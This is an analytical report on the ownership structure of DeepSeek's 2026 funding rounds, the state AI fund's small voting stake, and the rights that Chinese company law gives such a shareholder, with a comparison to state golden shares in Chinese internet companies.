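Registered amounts can be mistaken for the prices investors paid. TMTPost gives Tencent's contribution to the second round as 328.9 million yuan, which is its registered contribution to the partnership Hangzhou Chengyan. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, about thirty times as much. For each yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital that the partnership holds, it registered almost exactly 1,000 yuan, while its partners paid about 30,400 yuan. Misreading DeepSeek's own entry in the same way would put the price of the AI fund's stake at 46,000 yuan.

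It is also wrong to divide the fund's total payments by the latest valuation, because the shares it bought in June have since gained value. If the fund paid 980 million yuan in each round, this method gives 1.96 billion out of 605.5 billion, or 0.32%, but the true figure would be 0.39%.

The widely quoted 0.28% was the fund's direct stake between July and November 2026. Since the second round, that stake has been either higher or lower, depending on who bought the 32,237 yuan of leftover shares.

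## Why the fund got a vote and the other investors did not

Most of DeepSeek's outside investors hold their stakes indirectly, at least two steps away from the company. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site that announced its investment in November 2026, is an example that is easy to trace. TechNode's *Zhihu discloses indirect investment in DeepSeek through fund* (2026) names the fund Zhihu used, and company records show the other steps.

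1. Zhihu paid an undisclosed sum into Tianjin Lisi Xingshen, a fund connected with the venture firm Monolith. Thirteen listed companies are limited partners in it, including Zhihu, the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue, according to 杨.
2. The fund paid 7.5 billion yuan into Hangzhou Chengyan, the holding partnership for the second round, and became a limited partner with 7.174%.
3. Hangzhou Chengyan bought new DeepSeek shares with the money it had collected and now holds 17.265% of the company.

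The fund's indirect stake is 7.174% of 17.265%, or 1.24% of DeepSeek. Zhihu owns less than 30% of the fund, so Zhihu's indirect stake is below 0.4%.

Hangzhou Chengyan is the only DeepSeek shareholder in this chain. Liang casts its votes through Hangzhou Chengce, the general partner of both holding partnerships, as 刘 noted. Neither Zhihu nor Monolith can instruct Liang how to vote.

Together the two partnerships hold about 24% of DeepSeek. Tencent paid 20 billion yuan over both rounds for an indirect stake of about 4%. If all these investors had bought their shares directly, Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en would still have about 75% of the votes, so Liang did not need the partnerships to keep his majority. But the partnerships let him vote the investors' shares as well as his own, and later rounds won't reduce his voting power as long as new investors come in the same way. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资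 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 100%, which is slightly too high if the AI fund also votes.

### What a limited partner can do

Under China's Partnership Enterprise Law, a limited partner may not manage the partnership's business or represent it to outsiders. In exchange, it can lose no more than the capital it committed, whereas the general partner is liable for all the partnership's debts.

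The law still lets limited partners make suggestions about the business, help choose the auditor and read the audited accounts. They can inspect the books when their own interests are at stake, and sue a general partner that harms their interests or neglects those of the partnership. They also help decide whether to admit a new general partner. They can expel the existing one only if all the other partners agree and there is a ground such as misconduct, gross negligence or an event named in the partnership agreement. At Hangzhou Chengyan, 31 investors would have to agree.

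All these rights apply to the partnership, not to DeepSeek. Tencent may inspect Hangzhou Chengyan's books, but they probably show little besides a block of DeepSeek shares. For information about DeepSeek itself, investors depend on the rights they negotiated. First-round investors got access to DeepSeek's financial information and priority in later rounds, both standard in venture deals, according to 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*.

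The priority proved useful in the second round, when demand exceeded the shares on offer and Monolith, IDG, Zhengxin Valley and Shixiang all invested again. The access to information may be worth less, since 杨 reported that investors in that round could get fairly little material about DeepSeek. Some investors tried to negotiate better terms through the fund managers but were told there was no room for discussion.

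The five-year lock-up is more unusual. Shares in ByteDance and OpenAI change hands privately, as 陈 points out. People close to Liang said he wanted the lock-up to screen out anyone hoping for a quick profit. There was little need to screen the AI fund, since its term runs to 2038. But the lock-up would end early if DeepSeek went public, 智东西 reported, and the company has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. The reported plan is to file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. If it does, the fund's freedom to sell would set it apart from the first-round investors for little more than a year. Listing rules would then restrict sales by earlier shareholders, including the AI fund.

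### State money without a vote

According to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, state investors supplied about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first. 杨 published the full list of partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, which identifies most of these investors. The payments in the table assume that the partnership raised 104.5 billion yuan, and the last column multiplies each investor's share of the partnership by the partnership's 17.265% stake in DeepSeek.

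| State investor | Share of Hangzhou Chengyan | Approximate payment (billion yuan) | Indirect stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, telecoms operator | 7.65% | 8.0 | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities, broker | 7.65% | 8.0 | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to China Life, insurer | 4.78% | 5.0 | 0.83% |
| China Telecom, telecoms operator | 2.87% | 3.0 | 0.50% |
| CICC, investment bank (two vehicles) | 1.91% | 2.0 | 0.33% |
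| Fund linked to SMIC, chipmaker | 1.60% | 1.7 | 0.28% |
| Total | 26.5% | 27.7 | 4.6% |

Adding the AI fund's 980 million yuan brings the total to about 28.6 billion yuan, or 27% of the round. So The Information's figure seems to cover these investors and the AI fund, but not any state money in the private funds on the list.

None of the investors in the table has a vote. 郑 confirms that the second round, like the first, separated investment from voting rights. China Mobile paid about four times as much in one round as the AI fund reportedly paid in two, but Liang votes the shares that China Mobile's money bought.

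The first round's 2% also leaves out some public money. It counts only the AI fund's contribution, although local state investors had backed the CATL and Monolith funds. 证券时报 reports that several banks, including Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and ICBC, also hold indirect interests through the National Green Development Fund, a state-backed fund for environmental projects. These interests are small, and several layers of ownership separate the banks from DeepSeek.

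Most of the state's money in DeepSeek therefore carries no vote, like Tencent's. Any explanation of the AI fund's vote has to account for why the fund got one when neither China Mobile nor Tencent did.

### Rules on holding state capital

DeepSeek has not commented on the details of either round, so the reasons given for the exception are outsiders' inferences. The evidence for the exception itself is stronger than it was in June, because Bloomberg's sources also said that the AI fund got voting rights and that Tencent and JD.com did not, according to *Sources*, Techmeme's summary of the Bloomberg story.

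The AI fund may have got a vote because it was not allowed to invest through somebody else's partnership. Some state investors have such rules. One stayed out of the second round because its own requirements ruled out "entering the structure", a person at an investment platform told 杨. If the AI fund has a similar rule, it could invest only by buying shares directly, and those shares came with a vote.

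The fund's other investments support this explanation. The company register lists it as a direct shareholder of about ten companies, including small ones where a political purpose seems unlikely. The fund seems to normally invest by holding shares directly. If so, the unusual part of the DeepSeek deal is that all the other investors had to join a partnership.

No general rule can bar state investors from the partnership, however, because China Mobile, China Telecom and the other state investors in the table joined it. If a rule kept the fund out, it would have to be the fund's own, perhaps in the fund's partnership agreement, which is private.

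The investor that stayed out had a rule against investing through the partnership, but DeepSeek did not let it buy shares directly, or at least the two sides never agreed on a way to do so. So a rule of this kind can explain why the AI fund asked for direct shares, but not why DeepSeek agreed.

Liang may have agreed partly because the fund's vote barely weakens his control. Its stake is less than half a percent, and he controls nearly all the other votes. But a small stake held by another state investor would have affected his control just as little. The AI fund ranks higher than an ordinary state investor, since two central ministries founded it and it invests to support national AI policy. DeepSeek can also easily justify an exception for the national fund to the other investors. If it had made one for an ordinary state company, China Mobile could have asked for the same.

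### Endorsement, protection and a symbolic presence

DeepSeek did not need the AI fund's money. It was turning investors away in June, and the fund paid less than the reported minimum. Liang still gave the fund better terms than any other investor received, which suggests that he valued something other than its money.

The obvious possible explanation is official approval. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026) calls DeepSeek "something of a state-favoured project" and describes the round as partly a strategic statement. 虎嗅网 goes further, calling the fund's vote a sign of "compute sovereignty", meaning national control over computing power. It says the vote gives the state a say specifically on computing matters, but cites no source for this. The Information's sources described voting rights in the company without that limit.

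The Next Web's own evidence of state favour includes curbs on travel by DeepSeek's staff. Those curbs were in place by the day the round closed, so the government was treating DeepSeek as important before the fund appeared in the register, though the purchase may have confirmed that status. The fund could also have given much the same endorsement without a vote by appearing on Hangzhou Chengli's list of partners, though fewer people would have seen its name there than on DeepSeek's own list of shareholders.

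Officials have also made little use of the endorsement. When Wei Wei of the industry ministry praised the fund's investments in October, he did not name DeepSeek.

A state shareholder might instead protect the company from the state. In The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that a government that owns part of an AI lab has a conflict of interest and may hesitate to act against the lab over safety, competition or content. She was writing about proposals for American government stakes, but the incentive would be similar in China.

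The AI fund's possible losses would also give the government very little reason to be gentler with DeepSeek. At the second round's price, the fund's shares are worth at most about 2.4 billion yuan, while the other state investors in that round have about 27.7 billion yuan at risk. If fear of losses does make the government gentler, the main reason is the money from investors without a vote.

The small size of the stake suggests a more modest purpose, which is to have the state among the shareholders. A symbolic stake would also explain why the reports mention no board seat for the fund. TMTPost singled out the entry of the "national team", a Chinese nickname for state investors, although it attributed the structure of the deal to Liang's wish for control.

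The second purchase fits a symbolic role less well. If the fund bought the leftover shares in November, as seems likely, it spent more than three times what it needed to keep its percentage unchanged. A symbolic shareholder could have let its stake shrink. The fund is also reportedly free to sell its shares, which an ordinary investor would want but which serves no symbolic purpose.

### Help with chips or a listing

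Angela Huyue Zhang explains the state's investment mainly in terms of chips. She and S. Alex Yang of London Business School describe China's approach as "platform state capitalism", in which the government manages its technology companies somewhat as Alibaba or Tencent manages the businesses on its platform. Alibaba has invested in AI developers partly by giving them credits for its cloud, which ties them to its computers. Zhang thinks the AI fund does something similar for the country. DeepSeek's open models have users worldwide, and the better they run on Chinese chips, the greater the demand for those chips will be.

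The fund's origins support her argument, since nearly all its capital comes from Big Fund III, which exists to build a Chinese chip industry. DeepSeek had also worked with Huawei to run its V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

But that work came before the investment. By the time the round closed, eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to V4, TMTPost reported. The fund could still push DeepSeek to rely more on Chinese chips. The second round suggests that DeepSeek had not yet settled on them, since it doubled its target partly because Nvidia servers had become so expensive. The price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising, according to The Information's sources, as relayed by 智东西.

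Zhang wrote before the round closed, and she was explaining the fund's investment, not its vote. Her argument applies equally well to an investor in the partnership. SMIC and the memory-chip maker CXMT both backed the second round but got no vote, even though they have a more direct interest in DeepSeek's choice of hardware than the AI fund does.

The idea that the fund is there to help DeepSeek go public has the same problem, because CITIC Securities, the state institution working on the listing, put about 8 billion yuan into the partnership and has no vote either. A well-connected shareholder might still be useful, since a STAR Market listing needs approval from the Shanghai exchange and the securities regulator. DeepSeek began to look like it was preparing for a listing a few months after the fund arrived, when it hired Yan Wentao, a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse, as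 chief financial officer in late September.

The fund's habit of buying shares directly, its rank and its small stake explain its vote better than DeepSeek's possible reasons for wanting state investors. The rank made the fund awkward to refuse, and the stake was too small to threaten Liang. Endorsement, chips and a listing are all plausible reasons to want state investors, but they don't explain why only one of those investors votes. This explanation would be much less convincing if the fund had invested in another company through a partnership run by that company's founder. This is possible because about six of the fund's roughly 16 known investments do not appear in the register.

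### What a state shareholder could cost abroad

DeepSeek gave up little foreign capital by taking the AI fund's money. It had insisted on a round purely in yuan, and American investors could not have joined anyway. The United States has barred its investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025 (Lazarus, 2026, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*).

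DeepSeek's reputation is more exposed. Lazarus credited the Chinese government with the first outside investment in DeepSeek, though the AI fund went on to supply only 2% of the round. Whatever the percentage, the Chinese state owns shares in DeepSeek, and a foreign official who wants to keep the company out can now confirm this in a public register. The fund's vote makes the state's ownership look a little worse.

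Foreign governments were restricting DeepSeek long before they could make this argument. Italy's data-protection authority blocked its app in January 2025, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices within days. They cited privacy and security. The AI fund bought its shares about 17 months later. The American government has also considered blacklisting the company but delayed doing so, a decision that a commentary in Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, linked to a dilemma over export controls.

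We can show that the stake itself hurt DeepSeek only if an official order or a customer's purchasing policy cites the state shareholding as a reason. Customers who send their data to DeepSeek's servers have the most reason to care who owns the company. Those who run its open models on their own machines have less, because their data never reaches DeepSeek.

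## What a holder of less than half a percent can do under Chinese company law

DeepSeek is a limited liability company, the usual legal form for a Chinese business with only a few owners. China's Company Law, whose current version took effect on 1 July 2024, gives every shareholder in one certain rights, however small the stake, and reserves others for holders of at least 10%. The company's articles, the internal rules adopted by shareholders, can change many of these defaults.

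### What shareholders decide, and by what majority

Article 65 gives shareholders votes in proportion to their capital contributions unless the articles of association provide otherwise. Under Article 66, an ordinary decision needs more than half of the votes and a major one needs at least two-thirds. Major decisions are changes to the articles of association or the registered capital, mergers, divisions, dissolution and conversion to another type of company. Both thresholds are based on all the votes in the company, so being absent has the same effect as voting against.

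Article 59 lets shareholders elect directors, approve the distribution of profits and make the major decisions above, while Article 67 leaves business plans, investments and the hiring of managers to the board. Unless DeepSeek's articles of association give shareholders more powers, they don't vote on whether to release a model openly or which chips to buy. The 2024 version of the law shifted more decisions to the board, according to Han Kun's *从争议解决视角看新《公司法》下中小股东权利保护* (2024), a law firm's guide to the rights of small shareholders.

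Holders of 10% of the votes can demand a shareholders' meeting (Article 62) and call one themselves if the directors and supervisors fail to (Article 63). They can also ask a court to dissolve a company whose management has broken down, if keeping it going would cause shareholders heavy losses and nothing else would solve the problem (Article 231). If the AI fund bought the leftover shares in November, it has about 0.39%, roughly a twenty-fifth of the 10% it needs. Buying enough shares from existing shareholders to reach 10% would cost about 58 billion yuan at the second round's price, nearly all of the fund's 60.06 billion.

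In most companies, small shareholders can reach such thresholds by acting together, but the AI fund has no one to act with because Liang votes the other outside investors' shares.

The fund has one small procedural advantage. Article 59 lets shareholders decide in writing without a meeting, but only if all of them agree and sign, so DeepSeek now needs the fund's signature to do this. If the fund refuses, the company must hold a meeting, normally with 15 days' notice. The fund would lose the vote, but it would learn of the decision in advance.

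### Rights that don't depend on size

The right to inspect records is probably the most useful to the state. Under Article 57, any shareholder may read and copy the articles, the shareholder list, the minutes of shareholders' meetings, the decisions of the board and the financial reports. A shareholder may also ask to see the accounting books and the vouchers behind them, but must do so in writing and give a purpose. The company can refuse only if it has reasonable grounds to think the purpose is improper and could harm it, and it must explain a refusal within 15 days. The shareholder can challenge a refusal in court.

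DeepSeek's books would show what it pays for chips and computing, and to whom. The inspection right also covers wholly owned subsidiaries, such as the Beijing one described in *DeepSeek* (2025), a profile by the data company Exovera. It doesn't cover model weights, training data or research plans, which are not on Article 57's list. The holding partnerships have the same right as the fund, but Liang decides whether they use it.

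DeepSeek could argue that it may refuse to open its books to the AI fund. The fund also owns part of Moonshot, a direct competitor, which could give DeepSeek reason to suspect an improper purpose. Anyone who reads the books must obey the laws on trade secrets.

When a limited liability company issues new capital, Article 227 entitles each shareholder to buy a share of it on equal terms, in proportion to what they have already paid in. Only an agreement among all the shareholders can change this, so Liang cannot remove this right with his own votes. If the AI fund bought the leftover shares in the second round, it could exceed its entitlement only because other shareholders gave up part of theirs.

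Article 84 also gives shareholders a right of first refusal on existing shares. A shareholder who wants to sell to an outsider must tell the others the price and terms, and they have 30 days to buy on the same terms. The company's articles of association may set a different rule. The right covers only shares in DeepSeek itself. If Tencent sold its stake in the partnership Hangzhou Chengli, the AI fund could not use this right to buy it, because the partnership would still hold the same DeepSeek shares.

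Small shareholders can also sue:

- **For the company.** If a director or senior manager harms the company by breaking the law or the articles, any shareholder may ask the supervisors to sue. If they refuse or do nothing for 30 days, the shareholder may sue on the company's behalf (Article 189).
- **For itself.** A shareholder whose own interests suffer from such a breach may sue the director or manager directly (Article 190).
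- **Against a decision.** A shareholder has 60 days to ask a court to cancel a decision that violates the articles or came from a faulty procedure, unless the fault was minor and didn't affect the result (Article 26).

Under Article 89, if the fund votes against a merger or the sale of DeepSeek's main assets and loses, it can require DeepSeek to buy its shares at a reasonable price. It can do the same if the controlling shareholder seriously abuses his position, or if DeepSeek is profitable for five years in a row without a payout. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so it cannot meet the five-year condition before 2028. Article 89 lets the fund sell its shares but not stop the decision it objects to.

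### A vote after the second round

The table shows the votes since November 2026, assuming that the fund bought the leftover shares and that DeepSeek's articles keep votes in proportion to capital.

| Shareholder | Registered capital (yuan) | Votes | Who casts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 9,900,000 | 49.70% | Its general partner, Ningbo Chengpu |
| Liang Wenfeng | 5,100,000 | 25.60% | Liang |
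| Hangzhou Chengyan | 3,438,974 | 17.27% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| Hangzhou Chengli | About 1,401,500 | 7.04% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| The AI fund | About 78,000 | 0.39% | Guozhi |

The largest block belongs to Ningbo Cheng'en, so it matters who controls that partnership. According to Exovera, in January 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang, held 50.1% of it, another partnership called Ningbo Chengxin held 49.8%, and Ningbo Chengpu held 0.1%. Exovera also names Chengpu as the company that represents Cheng'en, which is the general partner's job. Chengpu's legal representative, who signs for it, is a different person, Liang Jian. But the founder appears to own 68.21% of Chengpu, which would normally let him replace Liang Jian.

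The 68.21% needs some explanation. Exovera gives this figure for both Chengpu and Chengxin but presents it as the holding of High-Flyer's parent group. It makes more sense as Liang's own, because it then reproduces a figure from November 2026. IT之家 put Liang's direct and indirect share of DeepSeek after the second round at 67.42%, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. Liang owns 50.1% of Cheng'en directly and 68.21% of the remaining 49.9% through the other two partners. Together that is 84.14%.
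2. Cheng'en owns 49.70% of DeepSeek, so Liang's part of its stake is 41.82% of the company.
3. Adding the 25.60% in his own name gives 67.42%.

The exact match suggests that Cheng'en's ownership has not changed since January 2025, unless the later calculation used old data. The same method explains the two figures for Liang's ownership in the spring. He owned 84.3% before the April capital increase, as Liu reported, and 89.5% after it, as the Financial Times reported. Both figures count only what he owned.

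The 67.42% is therefore Liang's economic share, and he controls many more votes than that. If he proposed issuing new shares, which is a major decision, and the AI fund opposed him, he would win by 99.61% to 0.39%. If the two holding partnerships cast no votes, he would still have 75.31%. Even if the other owners of Cheng'en could separate their part of its block and vote against him, his 67.42% would exceed the two-thirds threshold by three-quarters of a percentage point. The fund would need about 85 times its present stake to block a major decision.

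If Liang lost control of Ningbo Cheng'en, for example through an inheritance, the AI fund's 0.39% would settle every ordinary decision, including the election of directors. Cheng'en would have 49.70% of the votes and Liang, with the two holding partnerships, would have 49.90%, so neither side would have a majority. The fund's position is new, because before November Cheng'en had a majority by itself. It also depends on who bought the leftover shares. If it was Liang or Hangzhou Chengli, his side would have 50.07% and would not need the fund. Such a split is a remote possibility while Liang owns 84% of Cheng'en.

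Article 15 contains a narrower exception that applies even while Liang controls everything else. When a company guarantees a debt of a shareholder or of the person who controls the company, neither that shareholder nor any shareholder under the controller's influence may vote on the guarantee. The other shareholders at the meeting decide by a majority. If DeepSeek proposed to guarantee a bank loan to Liang, then Liang, Cheng'en and both holding partnerships could not vote, which would leave the AI fund as the only voter. No such loan has been reported, but Liang might well want one, since he has reportedly put 20 billion yuan into the company.

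### Where a veto or a board seat could come from

A small shareholder can have far more power than its percentage suggests if the company's articles of association provide for it. They may give its shares extra votes (Article 65), add to the matters that shareholders decide (Article 59) or set special voting procedures (Article 66). For example, a clause requiring the AI fund's consent before DeepSeek moves its research abroad would let the fund veto such a move even with a 0.39% stake. The state has obtained such vetoes at Chinese internet companies.

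The same promise could be in a private agreement between the fund and Liang. Article 26 lets a court cancel a decision that violates the company's articles of association, but it doesn't mention private agreements, so the fund might only be able to sue for breach of contract. A contract would be harder for Liang to change, because he would need the fund's agreement, while his two-thirds majority lets him rewrite the articles. A careful lawyer for the fund would put the veto in the articles and require the fund's consent to change that clause.

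Neither document is public. DeepSeek must have amended its articles in July and November, because Article 46 requires them to name the shareholders and their contributions. Article 35 required it to file each new version with the registration authority, but the articles are not on Article 40's list of information that companies must publish. The public register therefore shows the new shareholders but not whether the fund received a veto.

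The Information's account, as 金融界 relayed it, does not mention a board seat among the AI fund's special terms. A board seat for the state would have been bigger news than the vote, so the sources probably knew of none. The fund could still have one, or the right to claim one later.

DeepSeek may not have had a board with seats to give. Article 75 lets a small company, or one with few shareholders, appoint a single director instead of a board. In January 2025, Exovera listed one executive director for DeepSeek, Pei Tian, who was also general manager, and one supervisor, Wang Miaojun, who came from High-Flyer's compliance department. Pei was still DeepSeek's legal representative in November 2026, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* (2026). Article 10 limits that post to a director or manager who acts for the company, so Pei kept a senior role, but other directors may have joined since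 January 2025. The company register normally lists directors and supervisors, so a seat is easier to check than a veto.

A board seat would in some respects give the fund more influence than its shares. Each director has one vote (Article 73), so a state nominee on a board of five would cast 20% of the votes, and would see business plans before the company acted on them. But shareholders can dismiss a director at any time under Article 71, so Liang could remove the nominee unless the articles of association or an agreement prevented it. Articles 180 and 181 also require directors to be loyal to the company and forbid them to disclose its secrets without permission, so state nomination alone would not make it lawful for the nominee to give DeepSeek's plans to a ministry.

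The fund's presence doesn't make DeepSeek a state company in law either. The Company Law has a chapter on state companies, which gives the Communist Party organisation inside them a leading role. Under Article 168, the chapter covers only companies that the state wholly owns or whose capital it controls. The known state investors in the second round, including the AI fund, together hold only about 5% of DeepSeek.

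### What the Shanghai listing would change

刘 recalled that Liang used to say he was in no hurry to go public. But by July 2026, DeepSeek had begun preparing a mainland listing, according to a Bloomberg report that TechNode (2026) relayed. It now plans to list in 2027 on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies.

In September, CITIC Securities had begun to examine DeepSeek but had not signed an agreement with it for pre-listing tutoring, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). Tutoring is the preparation that a securities firm gives a company before it applies to list. On 19 November, 刘 said DeepSeek planned to file its prospectus by the end of the year. There was no news of a filing by early December.

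Before it can list, DeepSeek must become a joint-stock company, a form that divides its capital into shares and suits companies with many owners. The conversion is a major decision, and Liang has enough votes to approve it. Outsiders will be able to tell from the registered name, which under Article 7 must include the characters 股份 after the change. In November the name still ended in 有限公司, the ending for a limited liability company.

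Several of the fund's rights depend on the present form, as the table shows.

| Right | Limited liability company (now) | Joint-stock company |
|---|---|---|
| Read the articles, minutes and financial reports | Any shareholder (Article 57) | Any shareholder (Article 110) |
| Inspect accounting books and vouchers | Any shareholder (Article 57) | 3%, held for 180 days (Article 110) |
| Sue on the company's behalf | Any shareholder (Article 189) | 1%, held for 180 days (Article 189) |
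| Put a proposal to a shareholders' meeting | Left to the articles | 1% (Article 115) |
| Demand a shareholders' meeting | 10% (Article 62) | 10% (Article 113) |
| First claim on new shares | Yes (Article 227) | Only if the articles or a shareholder vote grant it (Article 227) |
| First claim on shares sold to outsiders | Yes (Article 84) | None by law; the articles may restrict sales (Article 157) |

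After the conversion, the fund would lose access to DeepSeek's books, the most useful of its automatic rights, unless the articles set a threshold lower than 3%. It would also lose its protection against dilution and its power to sue on DeepSeek's behalf, so its legal position is strongest before the conversion. In return, it would get the published accounts that every investor in a listed company receives.

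A listing would also give the fund possible allies for the first time, because public shareholders would have their own votes. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the 1%, 3% and 10% thresholds. If DeepSeek sold new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company, the AI fund's stake would fall to about 0.35%, but it would need only a small part of the public shareholders to join it in making a proposal. Liang would still control nearly 90% of the votes. Majorities in a joint-stock company count only the votes at the meeting (Article 116), so his share of the counted votes would be even higher if small investors did not take part.

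### How much the lock-up exemption is worth

The AI fund is reportedly exempt from the first round's five-year lock-up, but the law limits its freedom to sell before and after a listing.

For now, Article 84 gives the other shareholders (Liang, Ningbo Cheng'en and the two holding partnerships) a right of first refusal on any shares the fund sells to an outsider. In practice, Liang decides whether to use it. If another state fund offered 2.4 billion yuan for the shares, roughly their value at the second round's price, he could match the offer and buy them himself. The AI fund can sell when it wants, but it can choose the buyer only if the articles of association allow it or Liang declines to buy.

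Article 160 bars anyone who held shares before a public offering from selling them for one year from the first day of trading, though the securities regulator can set other rules for particular shareholders. A listing would remove the fund's advantage over the other investors, because it reportedly ends their lock-up early.

The exemption works mainly as insurance against a failed listing. It would be worth much more in that case, because the first-round investors would have to wait until 2031, while the fund could look for a buyer years earlier.

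### What a prospectus would reveal

The prospectus should resolve most of the open questions about the fund's rights. Article 154 requires it to include the company's articles and to describe the types of shares and the rights attached to each, so any veto in the articles would become public. A side agreement is less certain to appear, because Article 154 doesn't mention side agreements and disclosure would depend on the securities regulator's rules.

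Under Article 144, a joint-stock company may issue shares with more or fewer votes than ordinary ones only before it offers shares to the public. Liang might want shares with extra votes to keep control as DeepSeek grows. If the AI fund received its own class of shares, Article 146 would give it a separate vote on major decisions that could affect that class's rights. Those decisions would need two-thirds of the class's votes at the meeting, so the fund, as the only holder, could block them with less than half a percent of the company.

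## Comparing the stake with one-percent state shares in internet companies

State investors have obtained board seats, and in at least one case a veto, at Chinese internet companies by buying 1% stakes. The Chinese name for such a holding is *special management share*, and English-language reports usually call it a *golden share*. The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is also tiny and state-owned, but these similarities don't establish that it carries the same rights.

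The Chinese state has commonly used special management shares since 2015 to influence private news and content companies, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups taking these shares to demand at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content, The New Zealand Herald reported. In 2017 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, ordered online news providers to adopt the system, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares*, a blog post by Sayari, a firm that sells data on company ownership. The policy therefore began as a way to supervise the press and did not cover building AI models.

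### Weibo's disclosure

Weibo, a social network with 567 million monthly users, is listed in New York and Hong Kong and must disclose details that other companies keep private. According to Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a company called WangTouTongDa (Beijing) Technology paid 10.7 million yuan in April 2020 for 1% of Weimeng, one of Weibo's Chinese operating companies. WangTouTongDa may appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto certain content decisions and certain financings. Weibo describes WangTouTongDa only as a third-party minority shareholder, but Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* attributes the investment to a fund that the internet regulator set up.

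The choice of Weimeng follows from how Chinese internet companies raise money abroad. Weibo's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company with foreign shareholders, and Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, so Weimeng holds the operating licences and domain names. Four employees of Weibo and its parent company Sina formally own 99% of Weimeng, but contracts give a Weibo subsidiary their votes and nearly all of Weimeng's profits. Weimeng and the other companies under such contracts brought in 85.9% of Weibo's revenue in 2025. An investor with rights at Weimeng can therefore affect most of the business without owning any of the listed parent.

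WangTouTongDa did not sign those contracts, so Weibo cannot cast its votes or force it to sell. With 1%, it would still lose any shareholder vote by 99 to 1, much as the AI fund would lose at DeepSeek. Its board seat gives it more influence, but the other two directors can outvote its appointee, so it can stop a decision by itself only with its veto.

The price also suggests that WangTouTongDa wanted the rights more than the profits. It valued all of Weimeng at 1.07 billion yuan, although Weimeng and the other contract companies had revenue of about 10.6 billion yuan in 2025 alone. Such a low price makes sense if the contracts leave Weimeng's shareholders very little profit, but then a 1% stake is a poor financial investment.

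### ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou

The other well-known cases involve companies that now build large AI models. ByteDance develops Doubao, Alibaba develops Qwen, and Kuaishou develops the video model Kling.

ByteDance's case resembles Weibo's most closely. On 30 April 2021 the register recorded that WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology had taken 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology. Yang and Goh (2021) reported that this ByteDance subsidiary holds some of the licences for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The buyer belonged to the China Internet Investment Fund (the internet regulator's fund), the national broadcaster China Media Group and the investment arm of Beijing's city government, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). ByteDance had negotiated to keep the state out of its holding company,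 which also owns TikTok. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* dates the agreement to late 2019, more than a year before the register entry.

The buyer appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, Wu Shugang, who had overseen online comments at the internet regulator. Mezha.Media, summarizing the Financial Times, reported that Wu has a say in strategy, investment, mergers, profit-sharing and content. Directors of Chinese companies deal with most of these matters, so the list doesn't show that Wu can block anything. In November 2022 Chinascope, relaying a Taiwanese news agency, described a veto at Douyin as a rumour.

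Alibaba has sold two such stakes. In September 2022 a vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of a Shanghai unit of Youku, Alibaba's video-streaming service. It also put Jin Jun, the general manager of one of its subsidiaries, on the unit's board, according to Sawt Beirut. WangTouSuiCheng (Beijing), which belongs to the China Internet Investment Fund, later took 1% of another Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao. Inquirer Business' *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* dates this purchase to December 2022, but Daily Maverick's *Alibaba, Tencent fall on report Beijing taking golden shares* (2023) gives 4 January 2023.

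People familiar with the Guangzhou purchase said it was meant to tighten control over content at Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The subsidiary appointed a director named Zhou Mo, and The New Zealand Herald reported that the regulator has a mid-level official with the same name. The newspaper also reported that the state's rights in many of these deals were unclear. Neither Alibaba stake comes with a documented veto.

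On 26 October 2022 the Beijing Radio and Television Station, a state broadcaster, took 1% of one of Kuaishou's Beijing subsidiaries. The same day, Kuaishou appointed a director named Shi Yesen, which is also the name of an official at the station, the South China Morning Post reported. Kuaishou denied rumours that the station could veto the company's business decisions. It said that the deal did not affect the parent company and that the subsidiary was working with the station on content, according to ThePrint's *China’s Kuaishou says state broadcaster has no veto rights over business*. Kuaishou's denial does not rule out a narrower veto over content, like the one at Weibo.

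| Company that issued the stake | Date | State-linked holder | Stake | Board seat | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weimeng (Weibo) | April 2020 | WangTouTongDa | 1% | One of three | Certain content decisions and financings |
| Beijing ByteDance Technology | April 2021 | WangTouZhongWen | 1% | One of three | Rumoured |
| Youku unit (Alibaba) | September 2022 | Zhejiang Media Group | 1% | Yes | None documented |
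| Beijing subsidiary (Kuaishou) | October 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 1% | Yes | Denied for business decisions |
| Guangzhou Lujiao (Alibaba) | December 2022 or January 2023 | WangTouSuiCheng | 1% | Yes | None documented |
| DeepSeek | July 2026 | The AI fund | 0.28% | None reported | None reported |

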